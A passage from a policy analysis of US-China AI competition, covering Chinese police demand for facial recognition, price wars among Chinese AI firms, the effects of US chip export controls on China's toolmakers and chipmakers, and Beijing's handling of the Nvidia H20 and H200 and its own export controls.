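The Communist Party also wants to use AI to prevent unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how this affects the industry. The study combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts, which it matches to 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software.

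Police forces bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events in a quarter), police contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 contracts on an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

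Rapid local growth or some other factor might have caused both the protests and the purchases. To rule this out, the economists used local weather to predict unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a protest also breaks out locally, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy facial recognition. The effect of unrest predicted this way was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

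The purchases also appeared to reduce unrest. Some weather makes unrest more likely, but that effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. It was about half as large where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference.

The economists then looked at what happened to firms after their first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers, perhaps because police data and revenue helped the firms develop other products. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, though exports were rare,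 with only 176 deals in the whole dataset.

These results support a stronger claim about facial recognition than about Chinese AI in general. Beraja and colleagues deny that China's AI innovation is rooted mainly in repression. They measure innovation by counting software registrations, most of which are small improvements, and their data end before the boom in language models. Years of street video are much more useful for recognising faces than for building a chatbot. Chinese governments also spend only about $5.6 billion a year on AI products of all kinds, around a quarter of what the guidance funds appear to have invested annually in AI companies.

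Police demand drives industrial competition in surveillance technology and has little to do with AGI. This demand would almost certainly continue even if the United States were not seeking a lead in AI, because the Party would still fear protests. In this area, the United States was partly reacting to China. When it put SenseTime and Megvii on the Entity List in 2019, it cited their role in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

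### Price wars and the contest for users

In May 2024 DeepSeek, then a little-known company in Hangzhou, released a model and charged one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for every million tokens (words or parts of words) it read. Days later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered one for 0.8 yuan. Alibaba then cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free. The companies were afraid of losing customers to each other. American firms were hardly competing for those customers, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

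Companies have since begun competing for users as well as on price. Before the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan for promotions in its Qwen app, and Tencent promised 1 billion yuan in cash gifts to users of its chatbot, Yuanbao. Companies also give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that they hope to attract developers this way and then charge for support and other services. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a smartphone with an assistant that can operate other apps by itself. Such phones have had trouble accessing Tencent's WeChat.

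All this spreads AI quickly, which is the goal of AI Plus, but it can also slow progress at the frontier. Arcesati notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and a company that sells its models at a loss has less money to train new ones. The government dislikes price wars in general, and in the Five-Year Plan it promises to tackle "vicious competition" in industry through measures such as price governance and limits on capacity.

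Competition among companies mainly drives the industrial race, but it could also lead to a race for AGI without the state deciding to start one. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, among the few Chinese executives who talk much about AGI. If one of their companies made a breakthrough, its rivals would have to respond.

Chinese AI companies would still compete for Chinese customers if Washington lifted its controls and dropped its talk of a race. A slowdown by American AI companies would make more difference, because Chinese developers measure themselves against American models and sometimes learn from them directly. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using its models' outputs on a large scale to train their own. With fewer new American models to copy or catch up with, Chinese companies would probably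 advance more slowly, but they would compete just as hard with each other.

### Foreign pressure as a justification

Some of the spending that Chinese leaders blame on the United States may also have domestic causes. In the Five-Year Plan, the planners warn of "hegemony and power politics" and intensifying rivalry between major countries before they turn to weak demand, pressure on jobs and local government debt. An official who wants a new chip factory to increase local growth and win a promotion can justify it to Beijing by citing the foreign threat. Zeng's later work on AI as a security matter describes similar behavior among national leaders.

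It is hard to tell how often Chinese officials invoke fear of the United States because it is useful, since officials who are truly afraid would make the same speeches. This motive is more plausible for chips, where Beijing had ambitious targets years before the 2022 US export controls, than for AI Plus, which the State Council justified without mentioning the United States. It is also possible that the government is worried about the United States but prefers to talk in public about elderly care and productivity.

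American pressure can affect how much China spends on AI even when it is only a pretext. If that pressure eased, officials who wanted chip factories and computing centres would still want them, but they would find it harder to explain why indebted provinces should pay. American restraint could therefore reduce some Chinese spending that America had not caused.

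## How US export controls changed China's chip industry

The United States aimed its controls directly at chips, so any effect of American pressure on China's AI effort should be most visible in its chip industry. China already had chip subsidies, production targets and a state investment fund by 2015. The controls could have increased that effort even if China's chips are no better than they would have been otherwise.

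### From one supercomputer to a whole industry

In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. The Tianhe-2 team later finished the upgrade with a Chinese accelerator chip. Another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest in June 2016 using only Chinese-designed processors. An earlier Sunway machine had already run on Chinese processors in 2011, four years before the ban, although people often cite TaihuLight as proof that the ban backfired.

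The ZTE case made a much bigger impression. In April 2018 the department barred American companies from selling to ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American chips and stopped most of its business within weeks. Donald Trump lifted the ban that summer, but Chinese leaders had seen how easily Washington could shut down a large company. They treated ZTE as a turning point, Gregory Allen writes in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The central government told local governments to do everything they could to promote chips. It also began a five-year project to replace foreign parts, mostly American ones, in critical information systems, according to American Affairs' *The Future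 of China's Semiconductor Industry*.

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, initially to punish it for selling technology to Iran and obstructing the investigation. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Huawei got around the listing by continuing to buy chips that American suppliers had made abroad and by designing replacements for others, which factories outside China manufactured. The most important of these manufacturers was Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. In May 2020 the United States barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips Huawei had designed, and in August it extended the ban to almost any chip sold to Huawei. The company had used the delay to stockpile an enormous number of chips, but its revenue still fell by 28.5% in 2021, and it sold most of its smartphone business.

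Huawei's best hope of getting advanced chips made in China was SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. In 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending one to SMIC. The US Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but the strictest part of the rule covered only equipment "uniquely required" for advanced chips. Most equipment used for advanced chips can also make older ones, so the department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers in about six months.

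The October 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking equipment applied to all of China and restricted the expert help American citizens could give. Washington tightened them a year later, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* lists China's countermeasures. Beijing barred operators of key infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron and began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It also reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance programme.

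In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. TSMC had reached that generation of manufacturing in 2018. SMIC had relied on foreign machines to make the processor and had been working on the process since at least early 2020, but Chinese state media celebrated the phone as a defeat for the sanctions.

Later rules covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and in January 2025 the memory maker CXMT lost access to American tools. A further plan would have sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, 2025), but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. The US government has since allowed Nvidia to sell some restricted chips to China. But in April 2026 a House committee advanced another batch of export control bills (Chatham House, *AI export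 controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026), so Chinese companies still have reason to expect more controls.

### How the threat of a cut-off changed what Chinese companies bought

In 2019 YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker, began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain because it feared future US restrictions. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it full time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then, and the United States did not add it to the Entity List until 2022.

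That fear helped persuade Chinese companies to buy from Chinese toolmakers and chip designers. Beijing had given these suppliers grants, land and cheap capital for years, but had much less success in getting other Chinese companies to buy their products. Paul Triolo writes in *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* that, when left alone, Chinese companies in competitive markets preferred the best parts available, wherever they came from. A chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, and one unreliable machine can ruin the work of all the others. A factory manager who bought a cheaper Chinese machine could easily lose more in spoiled chips than the machine had saved.

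The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose a foreign machine is worth *d* more to the factory than a Chinese one, and that losing foreign supplies and servicing would cost the factory *L*. If the manager thinks the probability of a cut-off is *p*, buying the Chinese machine makes sense when

pL > d

If *d* is $10 million and *L* is $50 million, the manager buys the foreign machine unless the chance of a cut-off exceeds 20%. Before the ZTE case, few managers would have estimated the chance to be that high.

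Once factories place orders, the toolmakers have revenue to spend on research and can see how their machines fail in real production, which a laboratory cannot fully reproduce. Their next machines are better, so *d* shrinks. If *d* falls to $4 million, a cut-off risk of 8% is enough to make the manager buy Chinese. If the Chinese machine becomes the better value, the manager will buy it even without fearing a cut-off, and the reaction to the controls will have become part of China's baseline drive.

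Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell think the controls' most important effect was on buyers. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, they argue that the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. Triolo agrees, writing in American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) that without the controls Chinese chip factories would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools.

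The same fear can also make companies buy more foreign equipment while they still can. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023 and compared exports of restricted products to China with exports that the controls did not cover. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66.2%, worth roughly $11 billion a year. Some of that increase may have come from American companies, because Allen shows that American toolmakers were shipping a growing share of their Chinese orders from factories abroad. But exports from the European Union rose most, by 139%. Some Chinese buyers were clearly stockpiling, as executives at foreign toolmakers said in 2024 that their Chinese customers had bought more machines than they could quickly absorb.

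For a few years, then, the controls probably helped ASML and Tokyo Electron in China as well as their Chinese competitors.

### A test from 2007

The effects of the controls are hard to isolate in the years after 2018 because Beijing was expanding its own chip policies at the same time. An older rule makes a better test. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the "China rule" of June 2007, which required American companies to get a licence for certain exports if they knew, or should have known, that the Chinese buyer would use them for military purposes.

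The draft of the rule, from July 2006, covered 77 categories of physical goods. American companies objected, and officials reviewed the list and dropped 18 categories, leaving 59. The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only the 18, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in affected firms) − (change in comparison firms)

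The economists assumed that, without the rule, research spending at the affected firms would have changed after 2007 by as much as it did at the comparison firms, and they attributed only the difference to the rule. They also controlled for permanent differences between firms, for anything that affected a whole county in a given year, and for how fast and innovative each firm had been before 2007. Their data run from 2000 to 2013.

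| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from anywhere, by value | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications in controlled technologies | +361% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Affected firms could not replace the lost American goods with imports from other countries, and they did more research. They applied for more patents in the controlled technologies and in others, so they were probably also redesigning products and processes to work without the missing parts. Their Chinese suppliers applied for more patents only in the controlled technologies, as one would expect if customers were asking them for replacements.

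The design comes close to isolating the part of China's effort that was a reaction to the United States. Both groups of firms operated under the same government and in the same booming economy, and both had imported goods that American officials had considered restricting. In Richardson's equation, subtracting one group's outcomes from the other's should remove most of *g*, China's own ambition, and leave the response to America.

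It would not remove all of *g* if Beijing favoured the same 59 categories, which is a real possibility. US officials chose which goods to drop partly by how useful they were to China's military, and Beijing presumably cared about military usefulness too. China's plan for indigenous innovation began in 2006 and included a large project for chips. Electrical machinery, the customs category that includes chips, was one of the two largest among the controlled goods. Extra subsidies for those products would look like an effect of the rule. In the study's favour, the two groups' research and patenting had not been diverging before 2007, and private firms, which are less likely to receive state money, account for most of the response.

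The study could also understate the effect. Firms that had imported the 18 spared products knew that Washington had nearly restricted those products. If they started preparing for the next rule, the comparison group was reacting to the controls too.

When the economists matched each affected firm with a very similar comparison firm, patents still rose clearly, but the increase in R&D was no longer statistically significant. The number of patents granted also rose, so firms were not simply filing worthless applications.

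The 361% figure is the least reliable. It amounts to about 0.07 extra patent applications per supplier per year, from a base of about 0.02. The economists also had to identify suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014. A company that invented a good substitute in 2010 and won customers with it would appear in those records as a supplier that had innovated, while one that tried and failed might not appear at all.

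Patents and research budgets measure effort better than they measure capability. While the affected firms put more effort into innovation, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the extra innovation led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

The 2007 rule was also much narrower than the 2022 controls. It restricted particular goods for military users, and a Chinese firm that wanted to make a substitute could still buy foreign machines and hire foreign experts. The 2022 controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to find substitutes, but also restricted the tools, parts and advice needed to make them. The study is therefore good evidence that American restrictions can increase Chinese effort, but weak evidence about what the extra effort has achieved since 2022.

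### Chinese tools and chips since 2022

Estimates of how much foreign chipmaking equipment China has replaced vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. Shivakumar and colleagues write that Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls and 35% in 2025. The Korean newspaper ETNews explains in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (2026) that 35% is the share of installed machines, and that Chinese toolmakers received 23% of the money spent on new equipment that year. Chinese machines are used mostly in the easier and cheaper steps, so they make up a larger share of machines than of spending.

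Even as a share of machines, the 35% figure is ambiguous. ETNews takes it to cover all the equipment in Chinese factories and gives the previous year's figure as 25%. Such a rise in one year would require the total number of machines to grow by more than 15%, even if every new machine were Chinese, unless factories scrapped many foreign ones. The figure is easier to believe if it covers only machines installed during 2025, which is one possible reading of *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026).

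The research firm MIR has the most consistent series. Its figures appear in a Nikkei report, which 芯智讯 summarises in *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). Dohmen and Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) measure China's share of the world market in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026).

| Chinese toolmakers' share | Market | 2021 | 2025 |
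|---|---|---|---|
| All tools for making circuits on wafers | China, by spending | 10% | 21% |
| Etching tools | China, by spending | 10% | 37% |
| Cleaning tools | China, by spending | 23% | 30% |
| Polishing tools | World | | 12.6% |
| Deposition tools | World | | 9.8% |
| Lithography tools | World | | 0.2% |

Measured consistently, the Chinese share doubled in four years, which is fast but a smaller increase than a jump from 10–15% to 35%. For some products, the timing of the growth fits the controls well. An earlier CSET analysis found that China's world share in polishing tools, which flatten wafers, rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023.

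Stockpiling has also eased. China spent about $49 billion on chipmaking equipment in both 2024 and 2025, but the five largest Japanese toolmakers sold 12% less there in the year to March 2026, their first decline. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that YMTC wants domestic suppliers to provide up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory, although its most advanced memory still depends on foreign tools.

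Nine of the ten listed Chinese chip-tool makers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026) finds in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that gross margins mostly failed to keep up.

The shift looks even sharper in AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the company's share of the Chinese market before the controls at about 95%, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Huang has campaigned for looser controls, so he has reason to emphasise the harm they do. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28% in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

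A ban on Nvidia's best chips would have raised Chinese companies' market share even if they had made no more chips, so the number of chips shipped is more informative. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) gives Nvidia's shipments as 678,000, down 44% in a year. Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor newsletter that relays the same IDC report. These figures imply that Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by about 265,000. Huawei therefore made up for only about half of the loss, and this count doesn't reflect that Nvidia's chips are generally more powerful. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips have more than half of sales but the most demanding work still goes to Nvidia.

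China may not have made all the chips that Huawei sold. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, yet IDC's figures imply that it shipped over 300,000 in the first half of that year. Lutnick may have been wrong, or some of the chips may have come from Taiwan. The historian Chris Miller writes in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million chips from Taiwan's TSMC before the scheme ended in 2024. If Huawei used some of them in its Ascend AI processors, its sales would make Chinese manufacturing look more advanced than it is.

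Huawei's future output of AI chips depends on SMIC's production and on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Triolo cites a rough estimate of three million AI chips a year for the combined output of Huawei and smaller Chinese designers, which assumes that each wafer yields thirty good chips. SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors on the same production lines, and yields on the large Ascend chips remain low. CXMT is the only mainland company with a well-documented path to making high-bandwidth memory in quantity, and Triolo expects it to make mostly older versions in 2026.

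Beijing has meanwhile put more money into the industry with each round of its chip fund, known as the Big Fund. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first round came before the ZTE ban, the second a few months after Huawei's listing, and the third after the October 2022 controls. Together they raised about 687 billion yuan, 270 billion more than if each round had matched the first. American pressure may have caused some of that increase, but a fast-growing industry would have attracted more state money anyway. These figures are for money raised, and Triolo reports that corruption scandals in the fund have made officials slow to pay out the third round.

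### Trying harder and making worse chips

Shivakumar and colleagues conclude that any advantage America gained from the controls may be short-lived. Their case is strongest on Chinese buyers, who changed their behaviour after 2018. They are less convincing when they link a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, because the US did not impose the main ones until October that year.

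Allen argues in the other CSIS study that China might not have remained a customer even without US export controls. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, and China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and trained local suppliers and engineers, many of whom now work for its Chinese competitors. Until October 2022, foreign toolmakers were helping Chinese chip factories in a similar way by installing machines, solving production problems and sometimes doing contract research. More trade with the United States could therefore have produced stronger Chinese rivals.

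He also points to goals that Chinese planners set before the controls. A roadmap from September 2015 called for Chinese toolmakers to supply 30% of the equipment for fairly advanced chips by 2025 and for China to produce its own EUV machine by 2030. China was therefore aiming for its own EUV machine years before the Dutch ban stopped it from buying one, although the project now looks like a response to that ban. The ban probably turned a long-term goal into an urgent project led by Huawei. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light, and suggested that usable production would not come before 2030.

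The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) similarly argues from the dates that the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency but made self-sufficiency harder to achieve. Triolo rejects the claim that China has always pursued self-reliance in chips aggressively. He says that people in the Chinese industry before October 2022 would have thought the present course both undesirable and impractical. Both accounts can be right, because officials in Beijing wanted Chinese tools all along, while the engineers and managers who had to use them mostly did not. American policy had most of its effect in the factories, where those engineers and managers worked.

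Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies more eager to replace foreign tools, but points out that they also need the ability to build their own. He collected research budgets from eight large Chinese toolmakers and found that the budgets grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. One explanation he offers is that the 2018 to 2020 controls alarmed China without stopping foreign experts and parts suppliers from helping it, while the 2022 and 2023 controls cut off much of that help when China's enthusiasm was already near its peak.

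Export controls can make Chinese companies work harder and still leave them with less capability. In a hypothetical case where the controls increase effort by 50% but cut what each unit of effort achieves by 40%, companies achieve 10% less than before (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Miller's account suggests that the real loss in advanced chips was far greater. He thinks that without the controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, bought many more, and probably become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. But in 2025 he judged China to be a marginal producer that depended on imports and smuggling.

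In Miller's alternative history without the controls, China makes far more of its own AI chips, but using Dutch, American and Japanese machines. Compared with that scenario, the controls seem to have left China with a stronger toolmaking industry but a weaker position in advanced chips. Figures for equipment localization reflect only the gains in toolmaking, so they can make the controls look like a complete failure.

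How long the loss lasts depends mainly on lithography. In early 2026 SMIC was still testing a Chinese-made machine of the generation before EUV, although the 2015 roadmap had called for China to produce such machines before 2025. Chinese factories have plenty of foreign ones to use in the meantime, since ASML sold most of its machines of that generation to China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

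If Washington dropped the controls now, Chinese factories that have already made domestic etching and cleaning machines work would probably have little reason to replace them. Triolo expects that by 2028 any new Chinese chip factory could run with half of its tools made in China, even without government support. But factories would almost certainly still order EUV machines from ASML, and China's capacity to make AI chips could then grow much faster than it does under the controls.

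## What China did when Washington eased chip controls

In 2025 Washington twice let Nvidia sell China chips that it had previously banned, which tested whether renewed supply would weaken China's drive to make its own chips. Chinese companies tried to buy them in huge numbers, but their government stopped most of the purchases.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, cutting its performance to comply with the 2023 controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for it, which amounted to a ban. In mid-July the administration said it would grant the licences. Reuters reported that Nvidia then ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC because of strong Chinese demand.

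Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the idea was to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to the Financial Times. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor". The regulator had some reason to ask, because members of Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

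In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By October customs officers were checking chip shipments at major ports, the Financial Times reported. Nvidia had held American licences to export the H20 since August, but sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in late October. Beijing also told state-funded data centres in the early stages of construction to remove any foreign AI chips.

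Beijing gave up relatively little by refusing the H20, which was deliberately worse than what Nvidia sold elsewhere. The H200 was a harder test.

### The H200 from December 2025

Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually. The chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them. That same week, Chinese customs told its agents that H200s could not enter the country, Reuters reported. Officials urged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS, and were reportedly planning to cap imports. At the end of January, Beijing conditionally approved about 400,000 of the chips, Reuters reported.

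The first H200 chips did not reach China until August. The United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of that allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The Information had reported in July that Chinese officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited quantities for training models, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, or running a finished model.

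The figures for the H200 show how far the companies and the state were apart.

| | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders for 2026, as Reuters reported in December 2025 | More than 2 million |
| American allowance, if all ten approved companies received the maximum | About 1 million |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as The Information reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Deliveries to several large internet companies by November 2026 | About 10,000 each |

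About 600,000 more Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, while Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales.

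Other evidence points to strong demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no special permission from Washington, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

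On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's new interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026), so we can't assume China made the decision.

By then Washington was tightening controls again. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres abroad that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It also restricts chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories still train their best models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which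 they reach through partners abroad.

### Why companies and the state disagreed

Companies buying AI chips, like factory managers buying machines, weigh the advantage of the foreign product against the risk of losing access to it. American licences lowered that risk, at least for a while, and Nvidia's chips were still much better for training, so going back to Nvidia made sense.

The government also had to consider how chip purchases affect the whole industry. Huawei's chips, like Chinese chipmaking tools, improve with use, but each customer has to work with a worse chip while its competitors share the benefit. Companies left to themselves will therefore buy fewer Chinese chips than would be best for the industry.

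The companies may have placed these orders without trusting Washington. A buyer who expects sales to be cut off soon has good reason to order as much as possible, as Chinese chip factories did with foreign machines before 2024. Either way, the easing weakened self-reliance among the companies, as a reactive account predicts, but it did not persuade the state to give up its plans.

### Four explanations for Beijing's refusal

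| Explanation | What it predicts | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline drive was always dominant | Beijing restricts foreign chips wherever Chinese ones will do, whatever Washington offers | Largely in 2025 and 2026, but not before 2022 |
| Earlier controls destroyed trust | Relief that Washington can easily withdraw changes little | Yes for the state, less clearly for companies |
| Beijing was bargaining for better chips | Beijing turns down weak chips and accepts strong ones | Only the first half |
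| Officials feared tracking or shutdown functions | Beijing keeps the chips out of sensitive work and relaxes if reassured | Partly |

The split between training and inference is the best evidence for the baseline explanation. Beijing allowed some Nvidia chips for training, which Chinese chips do worst, and protected the larger inference market, where Chinese chips were good enough. A government promoting a young industry would do this even on good terms with Washington. But Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before the controls, and Beijing did not stop companies from buying its chips. China already had some industry to protect then, since Huawei was selling AI processors in 2019. The controls later gave Huawei many of the customers it needed to improve those processors. Beijing may now be pursuing an old ambition with an industry that American policy helped to build.

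Distrust of Washington may explain why Beijing acted when it did. The United States banned the H20 and lifted the ban within about three months, which gave Chinese planners little reason to rely on the next licence. CSIS quotes the view that escaping the American "chokehold" matters more in the long run than "any temporary advances". Graylin's contacts in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour agreements. Huawei has accepted that it will stay on the American lists for good. This evidence is limited, because an official who simply wanted to protect Huawei would also talk about American unreliability. Beijing's response to a commitment that Washington could not easily reverse would help show which motive mattered, but Washington has not offered one.

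The bargaining explanation looked good in December 2025, when Washington offered the better H200 after Beijing had turned down the H20. Beijing then held back most of the H200s too, while its companies were short of computing power. It might still have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but Graylin did not include them when he ranked what Chinese contacts most wanted from Washington. The removal of companies from American blacklists came first, and he described access to TSMC's factories as more achievable than access to EUV machines.

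Fear of hidden functions fits the August 2025 advice about government work. It fits the later permits less well, since a government that thought Nvidia could spy through its chips would be unlikely to train its leading models on them. The risk of a shutdown could also be a security reason to steer inference to Chinese chips, because a shutdown would only interrupt a training run but could take down an inference service that millions of people use. But Beijing also seems to have tolerated large orders for the RTX Pro 5500, and no public evidence suggests that officials relaxed their position on the H200 because they had inspected it and found it safe. Officials probably had real security concerns about some systems and used those concerns as a convenient argument for limiting Nvidia chips in others.

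Long-standing ambition and lost trust therefore best explain Beijing's refusal, and they reinforce each other. But the refusal is limited evidence of how China would respond if the United States stopped seeking a lead, because Washington offered far less than that. It offered one older chip, taxed it, and kept its controls on newer chips and chipmaking equipment. Its stated reason was to keep China dependent.

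### China's own export controls

While it limited imports, China was also building export controls, some of which closely resembled American ones. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. On 9 October it added more and claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. The United States had used the same kind of authority against Huawei in 2020.

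The October measures came ten days after Washington extended its Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on the list. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, justified the measures by citing the military uses of rare earths. Both governments suspended their new rules for a year that November, with the American suspension running to 9 November 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025). Beijing was evidently willing to trade away this licensing rule, which can be suspended in a day. A chip industry would be harder to give up because it takes years to build and has factories and customers.

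China also keeps a list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell goods with military uses, much like the Entity List. In June 2026 MOFCOM (2026) added ten American organisations, explicitly in response to Washington's list of "Chinese military companies". It has also used the list in other disputes, adding 20 Japanese organisations in February for strengthening Japan's military capabilities and 14 from the European Union in July after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies over Russia. China would have had some of these disputes without any competition over AI.

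China controls exports of technology, as opposed to goods, through a separate catalogue that MOFCOM first issued in 2001, long before the American chip controls. In July 2025, MOFCOM removed traditional Chinese building techniques from the catalogue and added methods for making battery cathodes. The addition protects China's own lead, since it leads the world in batteries.

In October 2026 MOFCOM (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and 12 in solar power. The draft would ban the export of 14, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require licences for the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment, but companies had to register certain transfers immediately.

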